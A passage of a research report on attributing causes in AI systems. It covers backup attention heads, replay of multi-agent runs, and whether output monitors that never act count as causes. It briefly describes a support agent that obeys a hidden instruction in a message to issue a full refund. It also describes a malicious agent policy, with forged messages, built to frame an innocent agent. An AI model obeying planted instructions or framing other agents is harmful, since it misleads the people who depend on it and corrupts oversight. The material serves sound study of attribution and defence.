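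Some heads do take over work from others. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, so they do not act only as backups. When they gave these heads the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names in the original task as well. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue and that the name movers, which mostly come first, remove it after copying the name. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested how backup heads in Pythia-410M detect the loss of other heads. Fully ablating the heads that retrieve information made selected backups contribute more. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to those backups did not have this effect, so the backups must respond to changes that reach them through other components.

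### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads that wrote the right name after the knockout, which requires knowing what the backups are supposed to write. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a more general search. The investigator supplies a primary set, S, of components already known to do the work, and the method looks for others that become more important when S is gone:

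1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Restore the candidates, ablate the whole primary set, and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate in turn and measure the further change.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

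The size of a change is

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gave that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, since such a shift leaves the model's probabilities as they were. The measure needs no right answer, so the search can run on unlabelled prompts. For the name circuit, S contains the three name movers and the candidates are the other 141 heads. After the first run, the search takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts. It captures the combined effect of all the interactions between a candidate and the primary set without testing every subset.

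The subtraction in step 5 matters because a head that was important all along may also have a large effect in step 4. Only an increase in a head's effect indicates that it is acting as a backup.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are undetectable in the intact model. Let q be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not. Let b be the activation of a backup, and n the activation of an irrelevant component. Both are normally 1, and

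Support for the answer = q + (1 − q) × b

While the primary set is present, the support is 1 whatever the value of b, so removing either the backup or the irrelevant component changes nothing. A small change in b also has no effect, because the factor (1 − q) is 0. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score based on these ranks them equally. When the primary set is removed, the support equals b and the answer stays the same. Removing the backup as well then reduces the support to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

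Similarly, a shop that has only seen M answer cannot tell from the outputs whether the fallback R works or would crash, so it has to switch M off to find out.

The proof applies only to scores computed from each component alone, and real backups are rarely completely inactive. An investigator can sometimes find them in the intact model from other information, such as which heads tend to be active together.

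### How well the search worked

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues' eight backups provide a list to check against. Removing the three name movers lowered the average margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. The contributions behind that margin changed much more:

| Heads | Direct contribution in the intact model | After removing the name movers |
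|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution nearly tripled, rising by about 1.1, but the other heads' total rose slightly more, by about 1.2. Much of the recovery therefore came from outside the known backups, some of it probably from heads that stopped suppressing the right name.

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing effects before and after the removal. A gradient method that made the same comparison scored 0.938.

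These figures slightly overstate how well the method works. Only four of the eight known backups were among its top eight heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers scored 0.93 without removing anything, although it required knowing which heads were the name movers. The list of known backups is also incomplete. Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing anything, and it included two heads that Wang and colleagues had not labelled as backups but that behaved like backups in later tests.

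The result depended on which heads Gong and colleagues removed, not just on how much damage this did. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in harm to the task and in how much their removal changed the output. With these sets as S, the AUC averaged only 0.40. Rescaling does not explain the result either, because when they held the normalization steps at their values from the intact network, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

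### Freezing a backup

A head's contribution may grow without much affecting the output. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their outputs in the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random-head result varied widely between samples.

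A large loss in this test does not prove that the frozen heads are backups. Eight heads chosen by a gradient method included none of the known backups, yet freezing them produced a loss of 1.36. Freezing can also keep a suppressing head at full strength when its effect would otherwise have weakened. This may explain the loss of 1.62 from another ranking, which repeatedly selected a head that suppresses the right name.

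Gong and colleagues therefore also checked whether removing the name movers and the selected heads had the same effects as removing the name movers and the known backups. Removing the heads their method selected came closer to this than removing the gradient method's, both in the margin and in the model's other predictions, but the margin still differed by 0.99 on average.

### Other circuits and larger models

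Results outside the known circuit are weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with how much repair each head provided in a freezing test, using four primary sets and three kinds of prompt for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. Even for the name movers, it averaged only 0.204. The method can find a group of strong backups, but it predicts poorly how much repair an arbitrary head provides.

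Conditional co-ablation was also tested on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B, using sequences of random tokens that repeat. The primary set was the four heads most involved in continuing the repetition. In all eight models, removing these four along with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing them along with ten random heads, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5. But averaged over model families, the factor was 6.7 for conditional co-ablation and 6.9 for the best method that used only the intact model. The test measures total damage, so a method can do well by choosing heads that were already important, and a high score is therefore little evidence that the chosen heads were dormant.

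Studies of redundancy need to distinguish backups from components that contribute to the same output. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any one head alone would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Yet removing single heads reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Each head was contributing to the lead, which was large enough that the answer stayed the same without one of them, even though no other component took over. An investigator who records only the final answer could easily mistake this for a backup.

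Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found strong redundancy in small four-layer transformers that sort numbers. Removing certain early heads one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure overstates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average loss from one head instead of the sum of the losses. The joint loss also ranged from 10 to 73 points across ten training runs. Ye concludes that gradient scores overstate these heads' importance because the model can work without any one of them. However, the joint test shows that accuracy depended on them as a group, so the high scores were not entirely wrong.

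*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then searched what remained and found no strong, compact backup. The search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

There is less evidence about how redundancy changes with model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* detected repair in the Pythia, OPT and Llama families, but its experiments did not remove equal contributions from each model, so they cannot show whether larger models repair more. The largest model in Gong and colleagues' tests has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

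### Backups and the verdict on an output

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the one that acted in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation, and suggested using Halpern's work on actual causes to decide. For an output the model has already given, the responsible component is the one that acted. A fully dormant head contributed nothing to that output, just as R contributed nothing to a refund that M approved.

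As with R, the causal model has to include what the backup contributed to the answer. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup's activation is 1 even while it has no influence. If the causal model includes only that activation and the presence of the primary set, the case looks like overdetermination, and the two are a joint cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Adding a variable for the backup's contribution, whose actual value is 0, corrects this, because the answer disappears when an investigator holds that variable at 0 and removes the primary set.

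Freezing a head applies the same idea to a real network, where effects are matters of degree. The measured importance of the three name movers depends on how much of the network the investigator holds at its intact values:

| Held at intact values | Fall in the margin when the name movers go |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 |
| The eight known backups | 0.85 |
| Everything else | 2.52 |

The first row is the but-for effect, which shows what would happen if the name movers failed. The last row is their direct contribution, which better describes how the model produced its answer. On average, this contribution accounts for almost all of the intact margin of 2.57. The known backups were already partly active and contributed a smaller amount, 0.57, to the same margin. Only the increase in their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, describes what would have happened if the name movers had failed.

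An account of the model's reliability has to include that growth. Suppose an engineer traces a series of mistaken refunds to a few heads in M and disables them. If other heads can take over, M may go on approving the same requests, even though the engineer correctly identified the heads that caused the earlier approvals. Disabling the known backups as well may not be enough. In GPT-2 small, removing the eight backups alone lowered the margin by 0.30, and removing the name movers alone lowered it by 0.28, but removing both groups, eleven heads in all, lowered it by 1.30. Even then, the average margin was 1.27 in favour of the right name.

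## Replaying a run of a system built from several models

A shop might replace the single model M with a team of AI agents, which are models that call tools and send each other messages. Suppose a planner passes a refund request to a researcher, which looks up the order and reports that the customer bought the item 20 days ago, when she bought it 200 days ago. A decider approves the refund because the shop allows returns within 30 days, and a payment agent sends the money. A checker is supposed to compare each decision with the order record, but it sends no message. To find which agent caused the mistake, the shop can use replay, which means running the recorded episode again with one step changed. Looking inside one network will not show this, because the error passed between models as text.

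### The procedure

1. Declare the outcome as a condition that a program can check, such as "the shop refunded an order more than 30 days old".
2. Record the messages, model calls and tool results, and anything the agents write to shared memory.
3. Fix the version of every model and save the random seeds.
4. Replay the run unchanged and check that it matches the record.
5. Change one step and let the run continue from there.
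6. If runs are not exactly repeatable, repeat both the changed and the unchanged version, and report how often the outcome occurs, with an interval.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lists five kinds of change: resampling an agent's action, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history that an agent sees, and switching to another model from that step on. The kind of change determines what the original run is compared with. For example, resampling the researcher's report tests whether the misreading was bad luck, while forcing the report to give the right date tests whether the misreading affected the output.

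The unchanged replays matter because the recorded run may have been unlucky. If the team makes this mistake only one time in five, most replays will end well whichever step the shop changes, and every step will look like a cause. Suppose instead that the refund goes out in all 20 unchanged replays, but in only 6 of 20 with the date corrected. The 95% intervals for the refund rate (by Wilson's method, which Shah also uses) are 84% to 100% and 15% to 52%. The report clearly affected the outcome, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 60 refunds in 200 corrected runs, the second interval would narrow to 24% to 37%.

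The fault may also lie outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment first, since a broken dependency or a badly written test can make a correct action look wrong. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately where it can. If replay can't isolate the cause, the case stays labeled "multi-cause" or "unknown". The aim is to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool.

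### Letting the other agents react, or pinning them

When the shop changes one agent's message, it has to decide what the others do next. It can let them react, or it can pin some of them to what they did in the original run. The HANSARD design of Sardianos and colleagues reports both results:

Effect with others free to react = P(harm) − P(harm if X is removed)

Effect with W pinned = P_W(harm) − P_W(harm if X is removed)

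X is the agent or event suspected of causing the harm, W is a set of events held at their recorded values, and P_W is the probability of harm with W held fixed. The first effect states the but-for test in terms of probability. The second follows Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause.

Suppose the planner sends a second researcher whenever the first returns nothing, and the second misreads the date 80% of the time. If the unchanged run always ends in a refund, removing the first researcher's report while leaving the planner free to react lowers the refund rate from 1 to 0.8, an effect of 0.2. If the shop instead pins the planner to its actual behaviour, which was not to send a second researcher, no report arrives. Assuming the decider never approves a refund without a report, the rate falls to 0 and the effect is 1. HANSARD would also report a compensation-set size of 1, because the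 shop had to pin one agent's inaction to reveal the dependence. As with backup heads in a network, the effect measured with the planner free to react is more useful for choosing a repair, and the pinned effect is more useful for identifying what produced this output.

Pinning the wrong agent hides a cause. If the shop corrects the date but holds the decider at "approve", the refund goes out every time, because the date can affect the payment only through the decider. An investigator should therefore pin the agents that would compensate for the change, but not the ones that carry its effect.

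A pinned or edited run can also create an impossible situation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) discusses replays that correct an error in the history an agent sees but leave the error's effects on the world in place. For example, if a wrong date has already led to a payment, an agent that reads the corrected date will find a payment that nothing in its history explains. To measure the full effect of the error, the investigator has to restart the run from before it happened or change the history and the world together.

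HANSARD limits what an investigator may conclude from a replay. A cause counts only if the lower end of its 95% interval exceeds a threshold that the investigator declares with the finding. If a search finds nothing, the report must give the largest set of events pinned in the search and may not call anyone innocent. Reading a log supports only hypotheses. A causal claim requires replay, and naming a company or person also requires matching records from independent organisations. An agent's account of its own reasoning does not count as evidence of a cause.

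Sardianos and colleagues describe this as an architecture rather than a system, and they report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how often the free and pinned effects differ in practice, or of whether a business could afford the recording and repeated runs. They consider the largest gap in the design to be the question of when a replay is valid.

### Checking that a replay matches the original

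The same inputs can produce different runs. Shah notes that outputs from commercial providers' models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most likely token, because the provider processes requests in batches and the rounding depends on the batch. A local model with a fixed seed that handles one request at a time avoids this problem. Du and Chen run their exact replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

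Ordinary software can also cause a mismatch, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found in an experiment without a language model. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark for agents, then continued from each with a fixed program in which tools failed at random. Five copies of each snapshot, started with the same seed, always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the original process's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

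Checking that the replays agree with each other is therefore not enough, and they also need to be compared with the original run. Comparing only the final grades would not have revealed the problem here, because they were the same in all the runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several published methods that replay agents' runs, but none reported a measured rate of agreement suited to its causal claims.

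### Attribution from the log alone

Most research on failures in multi-agent systems uses a language model to read the log and name the agent responsible, rather than replaying the run. The standard test of this approach is the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, each for one question. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The questions require steps such as searching the web and reading files.

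The task is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Although this definition is counterfactual, the labels came from three experts reading the logs, not from running counterfactuals. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours and marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, and the three then discussed those labels until they agreed.

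The definition is also ambiguous about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes every mistake decisive, because correcting any one of them makes the run succeed, and the label goes to the first. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter reading in which the system continues on its own from the corrected step, so the run might still fail if a later agent makes an unrelated mistake. The decisive step in the same log can therefore differ between the two readings.

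The best-known results from the original paper are 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step. They belong to different methods. GPT-4o identified the agent best when it read the whole log at once, and the step best when it read one step at a time. Random guessing would have scored about 21% and 12%. Scores have risen a great deal since:

| Method | Model | Logs | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
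| Whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | average of both kinds | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | average of both kinds | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once | Opus 5 | algorithm-built teams | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Adaptive influence graph | Opus 5 | algorithm-built teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive influence graph | Opus 5 | Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
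| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | Magentic-One | not reported | 33.3% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The three Opus 5 results come from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method turns the log into a graph showing which action used which earlier output, then follows the links back from the failure. Newer models account for much of the progress, since Opus 5 reached 46.4% on the algorithm-built teams just by reading the log. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, also use a graph to trace how errors spread. Their 52.7% is for both kinds of log combined, and the equivalent figure for Bakish and colleagues is about 47%.

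Magentic-One's logs are longer, up to 130 steps, and remain much harder. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.3% for Opus 4.8 with plain prompting, but its percentages imply a sample of only 28 of these logs, so each log changes the score by 3.6 points. Some of the successes may also require only surface cues. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a simple formula based on error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the Magentic-One logs, the formula matched a GPT-4o judge at identifying the responsible step, at 17.2%, and beat it at identifying the responsible agent, at 65.5% against 50.0%. The judge did better on the algorithm-built teams.

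A perfect score on the original benchmark would show only that a method agrees with people who read the same logs. A later benchmark, Who&When Pro, has firmer labels because its creators replayed the start of a run and then inserted one error. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300, and Jin and colleagues' method reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the benchmark. But inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on the Pro sample just by reading the whole log, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark.

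### Methods that run the counterfactual

Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carries out a decision the agent has already made, but a reader of the log might blame the call.

*Causal Agent Replay* keeps everything before a chosen step as it was, draws that step again from the same model, and lets the run continue many times. Drawing an early step again also redraws every step after it, so an irrelevant greeting at the start can seem to matter because the agent gets another chance at the real decision. Shah therefore selects the "point of commitment", the latest step at which a new draw still changes how often the bad outcome occurs.

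The rule works poorly when two steps share responsibility. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91. Shah's tool therefore also estimates Shapley values, which should be 0.455 for each step. On a simulated case of this kind, it estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

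In this case, correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Who&When's rule selects the first step because it came earlier, whereas the point-of-commitment rule selects the second. Both conventions are valid, but a score under one is weak evidence of the score under the other. Redrawing also misses consistent mistakes. If the decider always approves such refunds, redrawing its decision changes nothing, and only forcing a refusal would reveal that the decision mattered. Shah has validated the method only on simulated causal models with known answers, and it does not cover tools with real side effects.

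In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) look for corrections instead. For each step of a failed run by a single agent, a language model proposes up to three small edits, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures in arithmetic, programming and web research, but not all of these repairs were tested by actually replaying the run. For web research, a language model predicted how the edited run would have ended, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the arithmetic edits were tested. The model that proposed the edits could also see the correct answer. Without that answer, performance fell by 21 percentage points on one of the two web-research benchmarks and by 6 on the other. Some edits may therefore have succeeded by supplying information that the agent could not have had, and such edits do not show that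 the original step was a mistake.

Bonagiri and colleagues describe DoVer, a 2025 method, as the closest to their own. It is designed for teams of agents in which one directs the others. DoVer splits the run wherever the directing agent makes a new plan and uses the log to form a hypothesis about the failure. It then tests the hypothesis by editing a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resuming the run. This needs fewer runs than trying every step, but it can miss a cause that nobody would suspect from reading the log.

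### Audita

Du and Chen's Audita system is the most complete attempt so far to turn replay into a verdict. It works in five stages:

1. **Recording.** Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect the message should have. A sealed record makes later changes detectable.
2. **Production check.** The system checks whether each command had its stated effect and whether that effect reached the outcome. It discards commands that fail the check.
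3. **Grading.** It looks for causes under Halpern's 2015 definition and gives each a degree of responsibility, counting the witness. Sardianos and colleagues reject this step, because they hold that the degree does not apply when the other variables stay at their actual values.
4. **Replay.** It removes each proposed cause, holds the witness fixed and runs the episode again. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a declared margin.
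5. **Verdict.** It reports four findings for each agent or person: what duties they had, whether they breached them, whether they were a cause, and how much harm resulted.

The production check serves the same purpose as the delivery field in the refund assistant's log. Because the last stage produces separate findings instead of a single name, it can show that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or that it was a cause of the outcome without breaking any rule.

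Du and Chen devised an attack that shows why that separation matters. A malicious agent follows the policy "if the victim's message is present, send the harmful command; otherwise behave". This makes the victim's innocent message a but-for cause of the harm, and a faithful replay will confirm it. Across 600 simulated incidents using this attack and a similar one, the victim's degree of responsibility always rose to 1, but Audita never classified the victim as culpable because the victim had breached no duty.

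Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers answered in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and compared each method's verdicts with the true degrees of responsibility. The error adds up the differences, so lower is better:

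| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one component at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

The "true" degrees of responsibility came from Du and Chen's own definition, which takes duties into account. Without its register of duties, Audita did no better than changing one component at a time and clearly worse than the Shapley value, which ignores duties. Its whole advantage therefore came from applying the same standard that Du and Chen used to score the results. That standard also explains why access to the answers did not help. Under it, a solver that follows every rule and still makes an honest mistake is not culpable, but the version of Audita with access to the wrong answer counts it as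 culpable. Audita's lead over the Shapley value also depended on the model. With the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value had an error of 0.041 and Audita had an error of 0.111.

The second test, CulpaBench, consists of simulated accidents in a facility with several robots, with structures based on 42 public records of real robot accidents. Du and Chen worked out the correct degrees by exact replay:

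| Structure | Audita | Judge reading the whole log | One change at a time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each enough | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Same messages, but one command had no effect | 0 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Chain of commands | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Audita's perfect scores show that the software computes its definition correctly, but they are no evidence that the definition is right. The first two rows are more informative because their transcripts are identical and only the physical effect of the second command differs. Any method that uses only the transcript must give the same answer for both rows, so it must get at least one wrong. The preemption row is an easier test than it looks, because changing one command at a time makes no errors on it. The benchmark therefore doesn't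 seem to include a standby backup like R.

Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents that no component had caused. Audita attributed none of them to a component, but the language-model judges identified a component as responsible in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judges were open models, mainly Qwen2.5-72B, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The error rate may be lower with current models, but confirming that would require running the same test on them.

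### What Audita assumes

Exact verdicts require models and environments that the investigator can rerun identically. With a commercial provider's model, Audita can give only a statistical estimate and a score for how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones. It loses its advantage when it can't replay the run at all. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, while judges using the same model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

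The agents must also communicate through recorded channels. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside those channels, 0.157 of the responsibility became undetectable, although Audita did not assign it to other agents. Signatures prevent forgery only if nobody steals the keys. On a copy of the record without signatures, forged messages framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. Each additional candidate also doubles the computation the search needs, and a search over about eight candidates takes a second.

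Registering the duties is the most contestable requirement, because someone has to write them down before the incident. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A supplier that helps write the register can therefore protect its own component without altering the record. Audita makes the standard explicit, so others can dispute it, but replay can't show which standard is fair.

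### Failures to act

The register of duties also helps with omissions, which leave nothing in a log to remove. To test whether the checker's silence caused the refund, the shop has to insert the message that the checker should have sent, which is the opposite of an ablation. Audita represents each required but missing message as a separate variable. Without the register, the number of these variables would be unlimited, because components with no duty to object, such as the shop's stock-control software, also sent no objection to the refund.

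In one of Du and Chen's test accidents, a machine starts during maintenance and strikes a worker because nobody sent the required order to halt. Every command sent complied with the rules. In 74 such incidents, Audita attributed the accident to the missing order alone. Changing one command at a time always identified the innocent agent that had started the machine as the cause. Judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the party that had failed to send the order as a candidate.

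Omissions may be common in ordinary agent failures too. Du and Chen found that in 108 of the 184 Who&When logs (58.7%), a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit. A benchmark that allows only one culprit cannot record both the agent that made the mistake and the one that let it pass. In the mathematics experiment, where the aggregator had a registered duty to combine the answers correctly, a solver and the aggregator jointly caused 138 of 145 failures.

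Some of the silences counted in the 58.7% figure may have made no difference. Du and Chen identified the checking roles by their names, and nobody can replay these logs to see what an objection would have achieved. In the shop's case, an engineer could insert the message "this order is 200 days old" just before the payment and run the episode again. The checker's silence was a cause of the refund if the decider now withdraws its approval, but not if the payment agent sends the money before anyone reads the message.

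## Deciding whether a monitor that never intervened was a cause

In the team of agents, the checker stayed silent when it should have objected to a refund. When a monitor stays silent, though, it is usually because the draft it checked was harmless. Removing the monitor would not have changed that draft, so by the but-for test the monitor was not a cause of the output's safety. A shop would still be unwise to remove its monitor on that basis. Philosophers writing about moral responsibility have studied safeguards that never had to act, and their examples help separate what a monitor did from what it would have done if the draft had been harmful.

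### Frankfurt's case

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to reveal himself, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will force him, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what happened.

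*Responsibility and Control* (Fischer 1982) gives a later version that is closer to a software monitor. Black has put a device in Jones's brain and connected it to a computer. If Jones inclines towards voting for Carter, the computer makes him vote for Reagan. Otherwise it only watches. Jones votes for Reagan without its help.

In a causal model, Black has the same role as the standby fallback R. If an investigator holds Black's inaction fixed and supposes that Jones decided differently, the action does not happen. Jones's decision is therefore an actual cause under Halpern's definition, but Black's readiness is not.

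A monitor can guarantee a safe output in the way that Black guarantees the vote. Suppose M writes a harmless reply, and the monitor V would have blocked a harmful one. No harmful text could have reached the customer whatever M wrote, but the reply was harmless because of M. Only Frankfurt's point about causes applies here, since M is not a candidate for moral responsibility. The comparison also assumes that M has no information about V, just as Jones doesn't know about Black. If M's instructions mention V, V may affect the draft without blocking anything, and testing for that requires a different experiment.

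Peter van Inwagen objected that Jones could have avoided the particular vote he cast, because a vote produced by the computer would have had different causes and so would have been a different event. Fischer replies that this is not the kind of control that responsibility is supposed to require, because the computer would have overridden Jones's reasoning. For a software system, the disagreement is about how the investigator describes the output, because the monitor guaranteed that there would be no harmful text without guaranteeing M's particular sentences.

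Another objection concerns how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If the warning sign doesn't guarantee Jones's choice, he can at least begin to choose otherwise. If it does guarantee his choice because earlier events determine it, then calling him responsible assumes that people can be responsible for determined choices, which many opponents deny. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, acknowledges a tension here but thinks suitable versions of the example survive it. An ordinary output monitor avoids the problem because it reads a finished draft and doesn't have to predict anything.

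### Testing the part that acted

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza turned Frankfurt's conclusion into a test. As Cyr and Tognazzini explain in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, the test applies to the process that actually produced the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, and not to what the person could have done with an intervener standing by. The investigator keeps the same kind of mechanism and varies the reasons for acting. Using that mechanism, the person must recognise a good reason to do otherwise in an understandable pattern of situations, and must act on that reason in at least one of them. Situations in which Black takes over do not count, because his manipulation would be a different mechanism.

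An engineer can run a similar test on M by disconnecting V and changing the request. If M approves a refund for a recent order and refuses one for an order 200 days old, its answers depend on the age of the order, whether or not V would have caught a mistake. The engineer can isolate M because it is a separate program, whereas it is often unclear where a person's "mechanism" begins and ends.

The requirement of only one successful reaction is harder to apply to M. Fischer and Ravizza defend it by claiming that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Cyr and Tognazzini acknowledge that the requirement seems to make a severe addict responsible if he would resist the drug in a single far-fetched situation. Nothing supports Fischer and Ravizza's assumption for a learned model, so the engineer should check M's answers across the whole range of requests.

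In Carolina Sartorio's causal version, set out in *Causation and Free Will*, whether someone acts freely depends only on the causes of the action. Frank shoots Furt for his own reasons while a neuroscientist stands ready to make him do it. On this view, Frank acts freely because the relevant causes are the same as they would have been without the neuroscientist. Those causes can include absences. Someone who isn't addicted to coffee drinks it partly because nobody has offered her £100 to abstain, whereas an addict would drink it even if offered the money.

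Failures to act are more complicated. Sartorio describes a witness to a robbery who is too frightened and lazy to call the police, and who doesn't know that the phone lines are down. She says that his fear and laziness caused his failure to try, but not his failure to call. This raises the question of why the faulty lines should matter when the neuroscientist did not, since each guaranteed the result. Halpern's definition gives one answer. The neuroscientist never acted, so an investigator can hold him inactive while changing Frank's decision. The lines really were down, and if the investigator holds that fixed, no call goes through even if the witness tries. His failure to try and the fault are then a joint cause of his failure to call.

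### When an idle component matters

Levy argues in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* that we cannot simply set aside interveners who never act. Cova discusses one of Levy's examples in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well, but her fear of deep water is stronger than she realises and would overwhelm her if she attempted a rescue. A neurosurgeon has secretly given her an implant and would suppress the fear if she tried. She does not try, and the child drowns. Jillian seems responsible for the death, but she would not have been without the neurosurgeon, because she could not have saved the child.

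The neurosurgeon did nothing, but his presence apparently gave Jillian an ability. Levy concludes that we are not entitled to assume that Black's presence leaves Jones's abilities intact. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, describe Levy's argument as a charge of inconsistency, because people accept that an idle intervener can add such abilities but not that it can remove them.

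Haji and McKenna reply that Jillian gains no ability of the relevant kind. Clarke grants that she gains one but denies that Jones loses one. Cova suggests that the neurosurgeon changes what Jillian failed to do, because she failed to save the child with him present but would have failed only to attempt a rescue without him. What someone fails to do depends on what was possible, whereas Jones's vote depends only on what actually happened. Cova adds that readers judge Jones responsible without first comparing him with a Jones who has no implant, so Frankfurt's example would count against the principle even if Levy were right about the comparison.

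Cova's distinction works well for software. Suppose M cannot read handwritten receipts, but a transcription service would read one if M asked. M refuses a refund without asking, so the service never runs. If the receipt would have led M to approve the refund, M's failure to ask made a difference to the outcome. It would have made no difference if the shop had never installed the service, because asking would have achieved nothing. An investigator can hold an idle component inactive when asking what produced an output, but has to let it respond when asking what would have happened if another component had acted.

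### A guard when there is no threat

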